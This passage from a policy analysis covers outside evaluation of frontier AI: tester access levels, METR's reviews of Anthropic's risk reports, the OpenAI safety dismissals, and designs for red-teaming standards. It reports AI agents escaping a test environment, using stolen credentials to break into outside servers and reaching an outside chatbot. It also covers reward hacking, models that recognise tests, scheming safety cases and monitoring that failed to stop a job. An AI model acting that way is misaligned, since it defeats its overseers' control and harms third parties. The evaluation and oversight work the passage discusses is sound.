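An outside tester can bring different methods as well as a different employer, but only with enough access to use them. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide access into three parts: what testers can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. They then define three levels:

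| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Questions and answers, including versions without refusals or filters, and the model's written reasoning | Also further training on the tester's data, control of sampling, and the probabilities of output words | Also the model's internal activity and direct testing of its filters |
| Information | System prompt, safeguards and their measured performance, and a summary of internal test results | Also the methods behind those results | Also full internal reports, transcripts and details of the training data |
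| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suitable for | Minor updates or low-risk models | Large jumps in ability | Cases where the release depends on the result |

Deeper access makes a clean result more informative. A tester who can only ask questions and read the answers can't tell efficiently whether a failure is absent or just rare. With output probabilities, the tester can estimate the chance of a forbidden answer without waiting for one. Training the model further can reveal abilities that its refusals normally hide. Charnock and colleagues warn that one part of access cannot replace another. A detailed account of the training data will not expose a hidden backdoor, and access to the model's internals is of little use to a tester who has only three days.

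They match the levels to the Code of Practice's three standards for appropriate access: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. Under this interpretation, AL1 is the minimum for a company that has signed the Code. The interpretation is strict about time, because the Code gives 20 business days only as an example.

Practice has often fallen short of even AL1. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4, and that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found no company that had given outsiders more than 20 business days. A week is enough to run existing tools and find obvious weaknesses, but usually not to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

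The record is better in other respects. OpenAI and Anthropic have given the UK institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, several versions of their safety filters and details of how the filters work. OpenAI also confirmed to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. That is useful, but METR had to take OpenAI's word for it.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents that developers use internally, so it provides little evidence about jailbreaks by customers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, but no Chinese developer did. The assessment shows that one outside body can examine several competitors in the same exercise.

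Anthropic has since given evaluators more access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. The company also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture. It says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally, which is close to the Code's definition of independence.

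These relationships are hard to fit into that definition. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic announced a commercial partnership under which Accenture would train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude. A regulator would need to know how separate that partnership is from the evaluation team.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to the company, and no authority that Anthropic cannot withdraw. Gyges also argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

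The objection about authority is the most serious. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that banking regulators place inside banks. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisor after a bad report, but Anthropic can end its arrangement with METR. Social ties matter less if the evaluator publishes its evidence for others to check, but that depends on what the company allows it to publish.

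Several organisations now do this work, so a large developer could hardly claim the Code's exception for providers that search properly and find no qualified evaluator. A smaller developer might, since a handful of evaluators cannot examine every model, and those with employee-like access at one company have less time for others. The exception for models at least as safe as an earlier one is easier to misuse, because the provider makes that comparison with its own tests, and outside evaluators are there to check such judgements.

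### What withheld evidence did to METR's conclusions

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how much readers can miss if they see only the public versions. In the reports, Anthropic argues that its models pose a low risk of catastrophe. The reports cover more than red teaming, but they raise the same question of whether the evidence supports a reassuring conclusion.

The review in the first example depended more on careful reading than on access to secret material. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a staff survey, and METR found that the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative answer. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone,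 but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

The October review concerned misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

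The withheld material therefore changed the reasons for the conclusion but did not reverse it. A conclusion that relies on good monitoring can still hold if the next model is more capable, but one that relies on limited capability cannot.

Anthropic had the right to veto that review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions while the company was reviewing their work. That is reassuring in this case, but a veto still lets a company decide which reviews the public sees.

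In early November, METR published two more assessments, this time with far more access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, it put the central estimate just below two and added that exceeding two was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

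Both versions may be accurate, but they give different impressions of how close the company was to the line. A summary of red-team results can mislead a regulator in the same way, because an attack success rate "below our limit of 5 per cent" could be 4.9 per cent or 0.1 per cent.

The public cannot check most of METR's reasoning either. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was still able to disclose that there were redactions and describe the kind of evidence they covered. Any outside review should allow at least this much. A regulator should also require the unredacted version, since the company's reason for secrecy concerns its competitors.

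### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators also depend on employees who can explain what they are looking at. This dependence became the subject of a public dispute at OpenAI in October 2026. In July, the company had revealed that a group of its agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

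OpenAI then dismissed three safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the incident, and that Korbak was METR's technical contact. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not disclose the specific violations.

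The three dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI gave its reason only verbally, citing how Korbak had communicated with METR, and adds that talking to METR was the job. Wang says OpenAI cited Wang's access to an executive's email, which the company had granted for recruiting and which Wang had asked the IT department to remove. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter, the three say that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, and that they fear OpenAI will use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access.

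Nobody outside the company can tell from these statements who is right. Companies need rules on confidential information, and an employee can break them while working with an evaluator. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the dispute may discourage other employees from being frank with evaluators, because they cannot tell which disclosures were allowed.

Regulators could reduce the problem by requiring a written agreement, before an evaluation begins, on what staff may share and with whom, and by protecting staff who keep to it. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or inside the company, but it does not clearly cover ordinary conversations with a private evaluator. The American law passed after the 737 MAX crashes is a closer model because it penalises managers who interfere with the people doing certification work.

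### AI Assurance Levels

Testing arrangements vary so much that "independently tested" can mean a week of questions or months inside the company. In January 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit led by former OpenAI policy adviser Miles Brundage, proposed a scale to tell them apart. The scale, called AI Assurance Levels, runs from AAL-1 to AAL-4 and grades how much confidence an outside audit can support.

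AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems and roughly matches the best existing practice. The auditor still depends heavily on what the company chooses to provide. Higher levels require deeper access to the company and its models, and more checks on the company's statements. AAL-4 requires continuous verification that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. This might be necessary if rival states had to trust each other's compliance with a treaty. AVERI recommends AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

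The assurance levels have a similar name to aviation's levels but a largely different function. The severity of a possible failure determines a DO-178C level, which in turn determines the work the developer must do. An assurance level describes how much to trust the auditor's findings, whether they are good or bad. A regulator could combine the two by requiring a higher assurance level for models that could do more harm.

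For the provider with 5,000 clean prompts, an AAL-1 auditor might confirm that the submitted log matches the model and that the judge works, but might not discover nine other campaigns the provider never mentioned. An auditor at a higher level would look for them in the provider's computing records.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that the field is ready for this kind of auditing. Financial auditors check accounts against settled rules, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control, and companies rarely make precise claims that an auditor could verify. Cotra worries that standards cannot develop if the public has to rely on experts' private judgement.

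This is a strong objection to certifying a model as safe, but a weaker one for narrower questions. An auditor can already establish whether a campaign took place, how many attempts it included and whether the provider reported every run. But no assurance level sets a minimum number of attempts, so even a highly trusted audit could confirm that a provider had done a weak test exactly as described.

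### The case for testing in-house

Developers have good reasons to do most of their own testing. Their staff can examine a model's internals at any time during training and fix a weakness the day they find it. They also know which safeguards have changed recently. An outside team may spend its first week getting the software to run.

Secrecy is another reason. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluator who can retrain a model or probe its filters learns how to defeat them, and that output probabilities can reveal details of a model's design. Evaluators who work for several companies might also unintentionally pass know-how from one to another.

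Attackers target evaluators too. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March 2026, and in May tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security.

Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries already handle similar risks. Developers can keep the model on their own servers and let testers work through a controlled interface. They can issue accounts that expire, record everything a tester does, and keep the most sensitive documents in a supervised room. A single contact person can reduce the burden on other staff. These measures seem sufficient for AL2, which Charnock and colleagues consider achievable. Access to a model's full internals is less certain, since they know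 of no outside evaluator who has tried it on a closed model.

Outside testers are not always more careful than the developer. The same evaluation partner built the tests in all four of Anthropic's incidents. Relying on one supplier allowed the same kind of mistake to recur, much as a single attacking model keeps missing the same weaknesses.

Automated campaigns are cheap for the developer to run but expensive for outsiders to repeat, so it makes sense for the developer to do most of the testing and for outsiders to make the decisions that a conflict of interest could distort most. Outsiders could review the risk scenarios, label the answers used to qualify the judge, and decide in advance which campaign counts.

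Outsiders could also check how well the provider's red team finds faults. An independent team could prepare 20 altered copies of the model, each with a different hidden fault, and mix them with unaltered copies. The red team would attack them all without knowing which is which. If it found all 20 faults, the 95 per cent lower bound on its detection rate for faults of that kind would be about 86 per cent. If it found 12, a clean result on the real model would deserve much less trust, whoever employs the red team.

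## Three forms an adequacy standard could take

A regulator could set a pass mark, list the work every provider must do, or judge each provider's argument that its evidence is sufficient. China's standard relies mainly on pass marks, DO-178C is a list of objectives, and UL 4600 requires such an argument.

### A pass mark with a statistical certificate

The most detailed proposal for a pass mark is *Bounding the Black Box*, which Levy and Perl of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem published in April 2026. They point out that the main AI laws require risk to be acceptable but don't define acceptable risk with a number, and they separate the political decision about how much risk to accept from the measurement of that risk.

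In the first stage, a public authority sets two quantities before anyone tests the system. One, δ, is the highest failure probability it will tolerate. The other, ε, is the range of variation in the inputs, such as camera noise or different phrasing, over which the system must behave consistently. Levy and Perl compare δ to a speed limit, because a society that sets a speed limit accepts the accidents that still happen below it.

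In the second stage, the developer measures the system against those numbers:

1. Testers draw a random set of inputs that the system classifies correctly, such as images of pedestrians.
2. For each input, software makes many randomly altered copies, all within the range ε.
3. The system classifies every copy, and the software records the highest confidence it gives to a wrong answer.
4. If these scores follow a bell curve, perhaps after a mathematical transformation, the software uses the curve to calculate how often a wrong answer would cross a set threshold.
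5. The software averages the results over all inputs and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true one.

The system passes if the final figure is no higher than δ. Testers need its confidence scores but no access to its internals.

The case study is an emergency braking system that has to recognise pedestrians. Levy and Perl take aviation's 10<sup>-9</sup> per hour as the limit δ and divide it among three hazards: glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise. They weight the failure probability under each hazard by how often the car will encounter it, and the total must stay within δ. A developer whose system exceeds δ can then see which hazard to work on. They call the study a proof of concept and report no measured failure rate.

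Certifying a rate of 10<sup>-9</sup> with 99 per cent confidence would take about 2.3 × 10<sup>18</sup> images, because the margin in step 5 can be no larger than 10<sup>-9</sup>. At a billion images a second, that is 73 years of testing. Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's inequality is conservative. The bell curve is also doubtful at such low rates. A one-in-a-billion event lies about six standard deviations from the mean, and a few thousand samples will normally include nothing that far out to check the curve against. When researchers tested the method on text with typing errors, its estimates were within 0.17 percentage points of the exact figures. That is accurate enough for many purposes, but an error of that size is 1.7 million times larger than 10<sup>-9</sup>.

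Levy and Perl state that the method covers random variation, not deliberate attacks, which is its decisive limitation for red teaming. A certificate might show that typing errors rarely lead a chatbot to give a forbidden answer, but it would not show how the chatbot responds to jailbreaks. Even with typing errors, a language model's scores often fail the bell-curve check. Testers may then narrow ε until the scores pass, but the certificate would then cover conditions chosen for convenience.

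The first stage is still worth keeping. A regulator could publish a tolerable failure rate and a population of prompts, then choose a test for each risk, using random sampling for ordinary use and repeated adaptive campaigns with planted faults for attacks. Anyone with access to the product could rerun the test and confirm or overturn the result.

### When developers aim at the mark

Developers can optimise for a published pass mark. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines Goodhart's law as the tendency to optimise for a compliance metric instead of the outcome it was meant to measure.

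Woo reported in the Wall Street Journal that specialised agencies in China now help AI companies pass the official test, and Telecomlive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies* likens them to test-prep services. This coaching serves the rule's purpose if it teaches a model to refuse a whole class of forbidden requests, but if the model learns only the kinds of question in the test bank, the company gets its certificate without giving the public much extra protection.

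*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) describes how optimisation moves effort from untested qualities to tested ones. If the pass mark covers only single messages in English, a safety team with limited time will work on those. Broader tests reduce this problem. The paper also conjectures that a sufficiently capable model could degrade the evaluation itself. A model that recognises when it is being tested might be an example.

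This can happen without anyone intending it. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) found that models trained by reinforcement learning in regulated settings exploited gaps in the rules without being told to, because doing so increased their reward. The paper cites schools that teach to the test and banks that exploit capital requirements as precedents.

Repeated attempts can also defeat a pass mark. A model that fails on 1 prompt in 1,000 has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 3,000 independent prompts without a failure. If a developer tests 14 slightly different versions, all equally unsafe and each on fresh prompts, there is about a 50 per cent chance that at least one will pass, even if every test is honest.

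*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes several separate gates in place of a single score, so that a good result on one cannot make up for a bad result on another. Good behaviour on insults, for example, could not offset failures on nerve agents. A developer could still tune a model to pass each gate, so regulators would also need to use prompts the developer has not seen and count every attempt, including those on versions the developer abandoned.

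### A list of required activities

Instead of setting a result, the regulator could specify the work. For a moderately serious harm, a list might require the provider to:

- test every pairing of harms, languages, conversation lengths and attack techniques
- run at least three separate adaptive campaigns
- find most of the faults that outsiders have planted in copies of the model
- qualify the judge on answers that people have labelled
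- have someone outside the development team review the risk scenarios.

More severe harms would require more campaigns and more independent checks, as higher software levels do in aviation. A provider could budget for the work before training a model, and an official could check much of it without being an AI expert.

Records of how a company works are also useful evidence in themselves. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* that tests of the finished product cannot by themselves justify deploying a system capable of severe harm. Such tests describe the system's behaviour at one moment. Other safety-critical industries also examine how a product was developed and the organisation that developed it.

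The danger is that a provider could complete every item with a weak attacker and unimaginative templates, and so comply without making its model safe. Grading by severity also gives providers a reason to seek a lower grade for their models, since that can save them a lot of work. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) describes such behaviour as a rational response to rules that become stricter as assessed risk rises, with firms trying to reduce their formal exposure more than their actual impact.

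A regulator can limit this by assigning the grade itself and by including tasks that are hard to pass without skill. An unskilled team can write a respectable test plan, but it is unlikely to find 18 of 20 well-hidden faults. The list would also need regular revision, since a successful attack on a fully compliant model is good evidence that the list is incomplete.

### A safety case with red teaming as evidence

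Safety cases became a formal part of British nuclear regulation in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). They belong to a style of regulation that sets goals and lets companies argue how their designs meet them. This flexibility is attractive for generative models because a provider can explain why a new kind of test is better than the one a standard would have required.

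*Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, 2026) offers a template for turning red-team results into such an argument. Chen tested groups of three AI agents that had to pool resources to reach a target. In one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.1, a rule eliminated the poorest agent if the group fell short. In single-round games, the poorest agent was eliminated 81 per cent of the time when the prompt named it as the one at risk, and 22 per cent of the time when the prompt did not. When the prompt did not name it but games could last up to three rounds, the figure was 65 per cent, because agents often worked out the rule from the first elimination.

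The template has five parts:

- **Hazard:** the group fails, or shifts its losses onto a vulnerable agent, because of the rule.
- **Claims:** the tested models match the deployed ones, for example, and failure rates in the deployer's own trials stay within budgets set beforehand.
- **Evidence:** the red-team results and their statistical analysis.
- **Defeaters:** facts that would undermine the argument, such as a model update or hidden communication between agents.
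- **Monitoring:** what the deployer has to watch, and which changes require a new certificate.

The experiment showed that agents can work out a victim's hidden identity, so one condition is that a deployer may count hiding the identity as a safeguard only if it keeps monitoring. An attack success rate alone would not have produced that condition.

The template is weaker on the amount of testing because it compares the estimated failure rate with the budget but sets no minimum number of trials. Chen's benchmark used four to six games for each combination of conditions, rule and model. If a rule makes the group fail in a fifth of games, there is about a 41 per cent chance that four games will show no failures. A regulator should require the upper bound on the failure rate, not just the estimate, to fall within the budget.

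A standard can add some structure to the argument, as UL 4600 does for self-driving vehicles. Besides its list of topics and independent assessor, it calls for developers to define safety performance indicators, measurements that would show after release that a claim in the safety case was wrong. A chatbot provider could similarly track successful jailbreaks in real traffic and reopen its safety case if they were more frequent than predicted.

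OpenAI has also moved towards safety cases. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability adds complexity that makes aviation's rigour hard to match. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes a safety review of the model and its safeguards before staff can use the model outside research, and another before public release. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI may stop training or withhold a model if the evidence falls short. Before releasing its most advanced models, it tests their robustness again with an automated attack system, so automated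 red teaming is one piece of evidence among several.

An incident in the same report shows why the other pieces matter. On 20 September, an agent in training reached an outside chatbot through a misconfigured network service. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours. A case based only on containment would have failed, and one based on monitoring would have needed a much faster way to stop the job. OpenAI says it can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds.

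### Dependence on the reviewer

People who write a safety case usually want it to succeed, so they may overlook evidence against it. Barrett and colleagues examined Google DeepMind's public case that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, that is, by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The case assumed that to cause such harm, a model would need both the stealth of a top human performer and some awareness of its own situation, and it cited tests in which Gemini fell short.

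The reviewers looked for counterexamples to the assumption about stealth. One was a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024. Their other main example was a software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million, which is below their own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm. Both were accidents, but CrowdStrike's is enough to show that ordinary oversight can fail badly without any deception. The reviewers also concluded that the tests only weakly supported the claim about Gemini in real use.

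It is unclear whether Google DeepMind used this case to decide on a release or wrote it as research. The review still shows what a good reader can find and how much work that takes. Six people each spent about one day a week on it for three months, so a single round took roughly four person-months. The AI Office's 36-person evaluation unit could manage about 100 such rounds a year if it did nothing else. That might cover the most capable models, but not every product built on them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside groups, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which suggests that the pool of experienced assessors is still small.

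Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case rubber-stamps a decision. They also criticise AI safety cases that treat a model as safe because its developer found no problems at deployment, since these cases leave out the decisions made during development.

Reviewers can reduce confirmation bias by trying to show that the system is unsafe, as Barrett and colleagues did. They also recommend that reviewers form their own view of the main risks before reading the developer's. This seems a better protection than asking authors to be objective.

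### The 5,000 prompts under each design

Suppose the pass mark requires a 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate below 0.1 per cent, after correction for clustering. A regulator might treat the provider's file as follows:

| Design | Accept | Send back | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass mark | Nothing yet, because the corrected bound is 0.12 to 0.2 per cent | The sample, for more independent templates and a measured judge | Any extension of the result to other languages or long conversations |
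| Activity list | The prompts, as the part of the coverage work that concerns single English messages | The file, for the missing languages, campaigns, planted faults and judge qualification | A request to skip the missing work |
| Safety case | The statement that this judge flagged none of these answers | The argument, for evidence about the judge and the strength of the attacker | The conclusion that the model resists misuse |

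The provider misses the pass mark because its sample is too small, even though its judge flagged no failures. A standard should give this outcome a different name from a finding that the model is unsafe.

The provider can then repair its file. If its judge catches 80 per cent of harmful answers, about 3,750 answers to independent prompts, with none flagged, would meet the pass mark. But if the official population contains only fixed prompts, the model could pass and still fail against an attacker who adapts. The activity list would require adaptive campaigns, but a weak attacker could meet that requirement if the planted faults were easy to find. A safety case reviewer who noticed either weakness could object to it.

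Because the designs fail in different ways, a regulator has good reason to combine them. A list could set the minimum for everyone, with pass marks for the items that testers can measure. The regulator could require full safety cases only for harms serious enough to justify months of expert review.

### Who bears the burden, and the cost

With a pass mark, the authority has to justify the threshold and the population of prompts, while the provider has to supply the measurement. Levy and Perl consider this an improvement on current practice, which often leaves the burden with users and human overseers. With a list of required activities, the standard's writers have to be right that those activities are sufficient. A provider that completes them can say it did its duty even if its model proves easy to jailbreak, and a presumption of conformity would leave the authorities to show otherwise.

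A safety case places most of the burden of proof on the provider. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) starts from the principle that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. But if a case is approved by default when the regulator doesn't object in time, the burden shifts to an overworked reviewer. Barrett and colleagues hold that nobody can accept the remaining risk while defeaters (reasons to doubt the case) remain unmitigated. A regulator could apply this by withholding approval until it has accepted an answer to every serious objection.

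For a small provider, a lenient pass mark is probably the cheapest option. Sending 3,750 prompts costs little, and most of the money would go on writing independent prompts and labelling answers. Costs rise quickly for rarer failures, since Kaur's figures imply about 300,000 prompts for a failure rate of 1 in 100,000. A list has more predictable costs, but they are a greater burden for a small company than for a large one. Regulators could help by supplying shared attack tools, labelled answers and control models.

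The cost of a safety case is the hardest to predict. A small company may have no one who has written one, but its case can be short if the model clearly lacks a dangerous ability. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a draft template for developers behind the frontier, therefore starts with cheap preliminary evaluations. This is a better way to reduce small companies' costs than lowering the standard, because instructions for making a nerve agent are just as dangerous when they come from a small company's model.

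### When no feasible test can support the claim

Red teaming cannot establish some claims under any design. For example, no realistic amount of it can show that a model will never reveal how to make a nerve agent. Even after 20 campaigns in which every attack fails, the upper bound on the chance that the next campaign succeeds is still 14 per cent.

*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) proposes a weakest-link rule, under which a claim about deployment can be no stronger than the weakest evidence it needs. A provider with excellent coverage and a well-qualified judge would still be unable to make claims about adaptive attackers if it had no evidence about them, even if it tested many more fixed prompts.

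The regulator can ask for a narrower claim or a different product. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI offers its strongest cyber-defence and life-science capabilities only to vetted experts, through programmes called Daybreak and Rosalind. A claim about a few thousand identified users is easier to support than one about anyone who can sign up with an email address, although the provider still has to test the vetting. Levy and Perl suggest more human oversight and provisional safeguards where their own method does not apply. Human oversight is a weak substitute for that method when a chatbot is busy, and they cite research showing that people who supervise many automated decisions tend to trust the machine too much.

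If the claim still lacks support, either the provider or the public has to bear the consequences of the uncertainty. If the risk is that a model will insult users, a regulator can reasonably allow the release and rely on complaints, because the harm is limited and the provider can correct the model later. If the risk is that a model will help someone build weapons that could kill thousands, a later correction may be useless, so missing evidence should count against release. The regulator should announce this rule early, so that companies know before training a model that they may never have enough evidence to be allowed to sell it.
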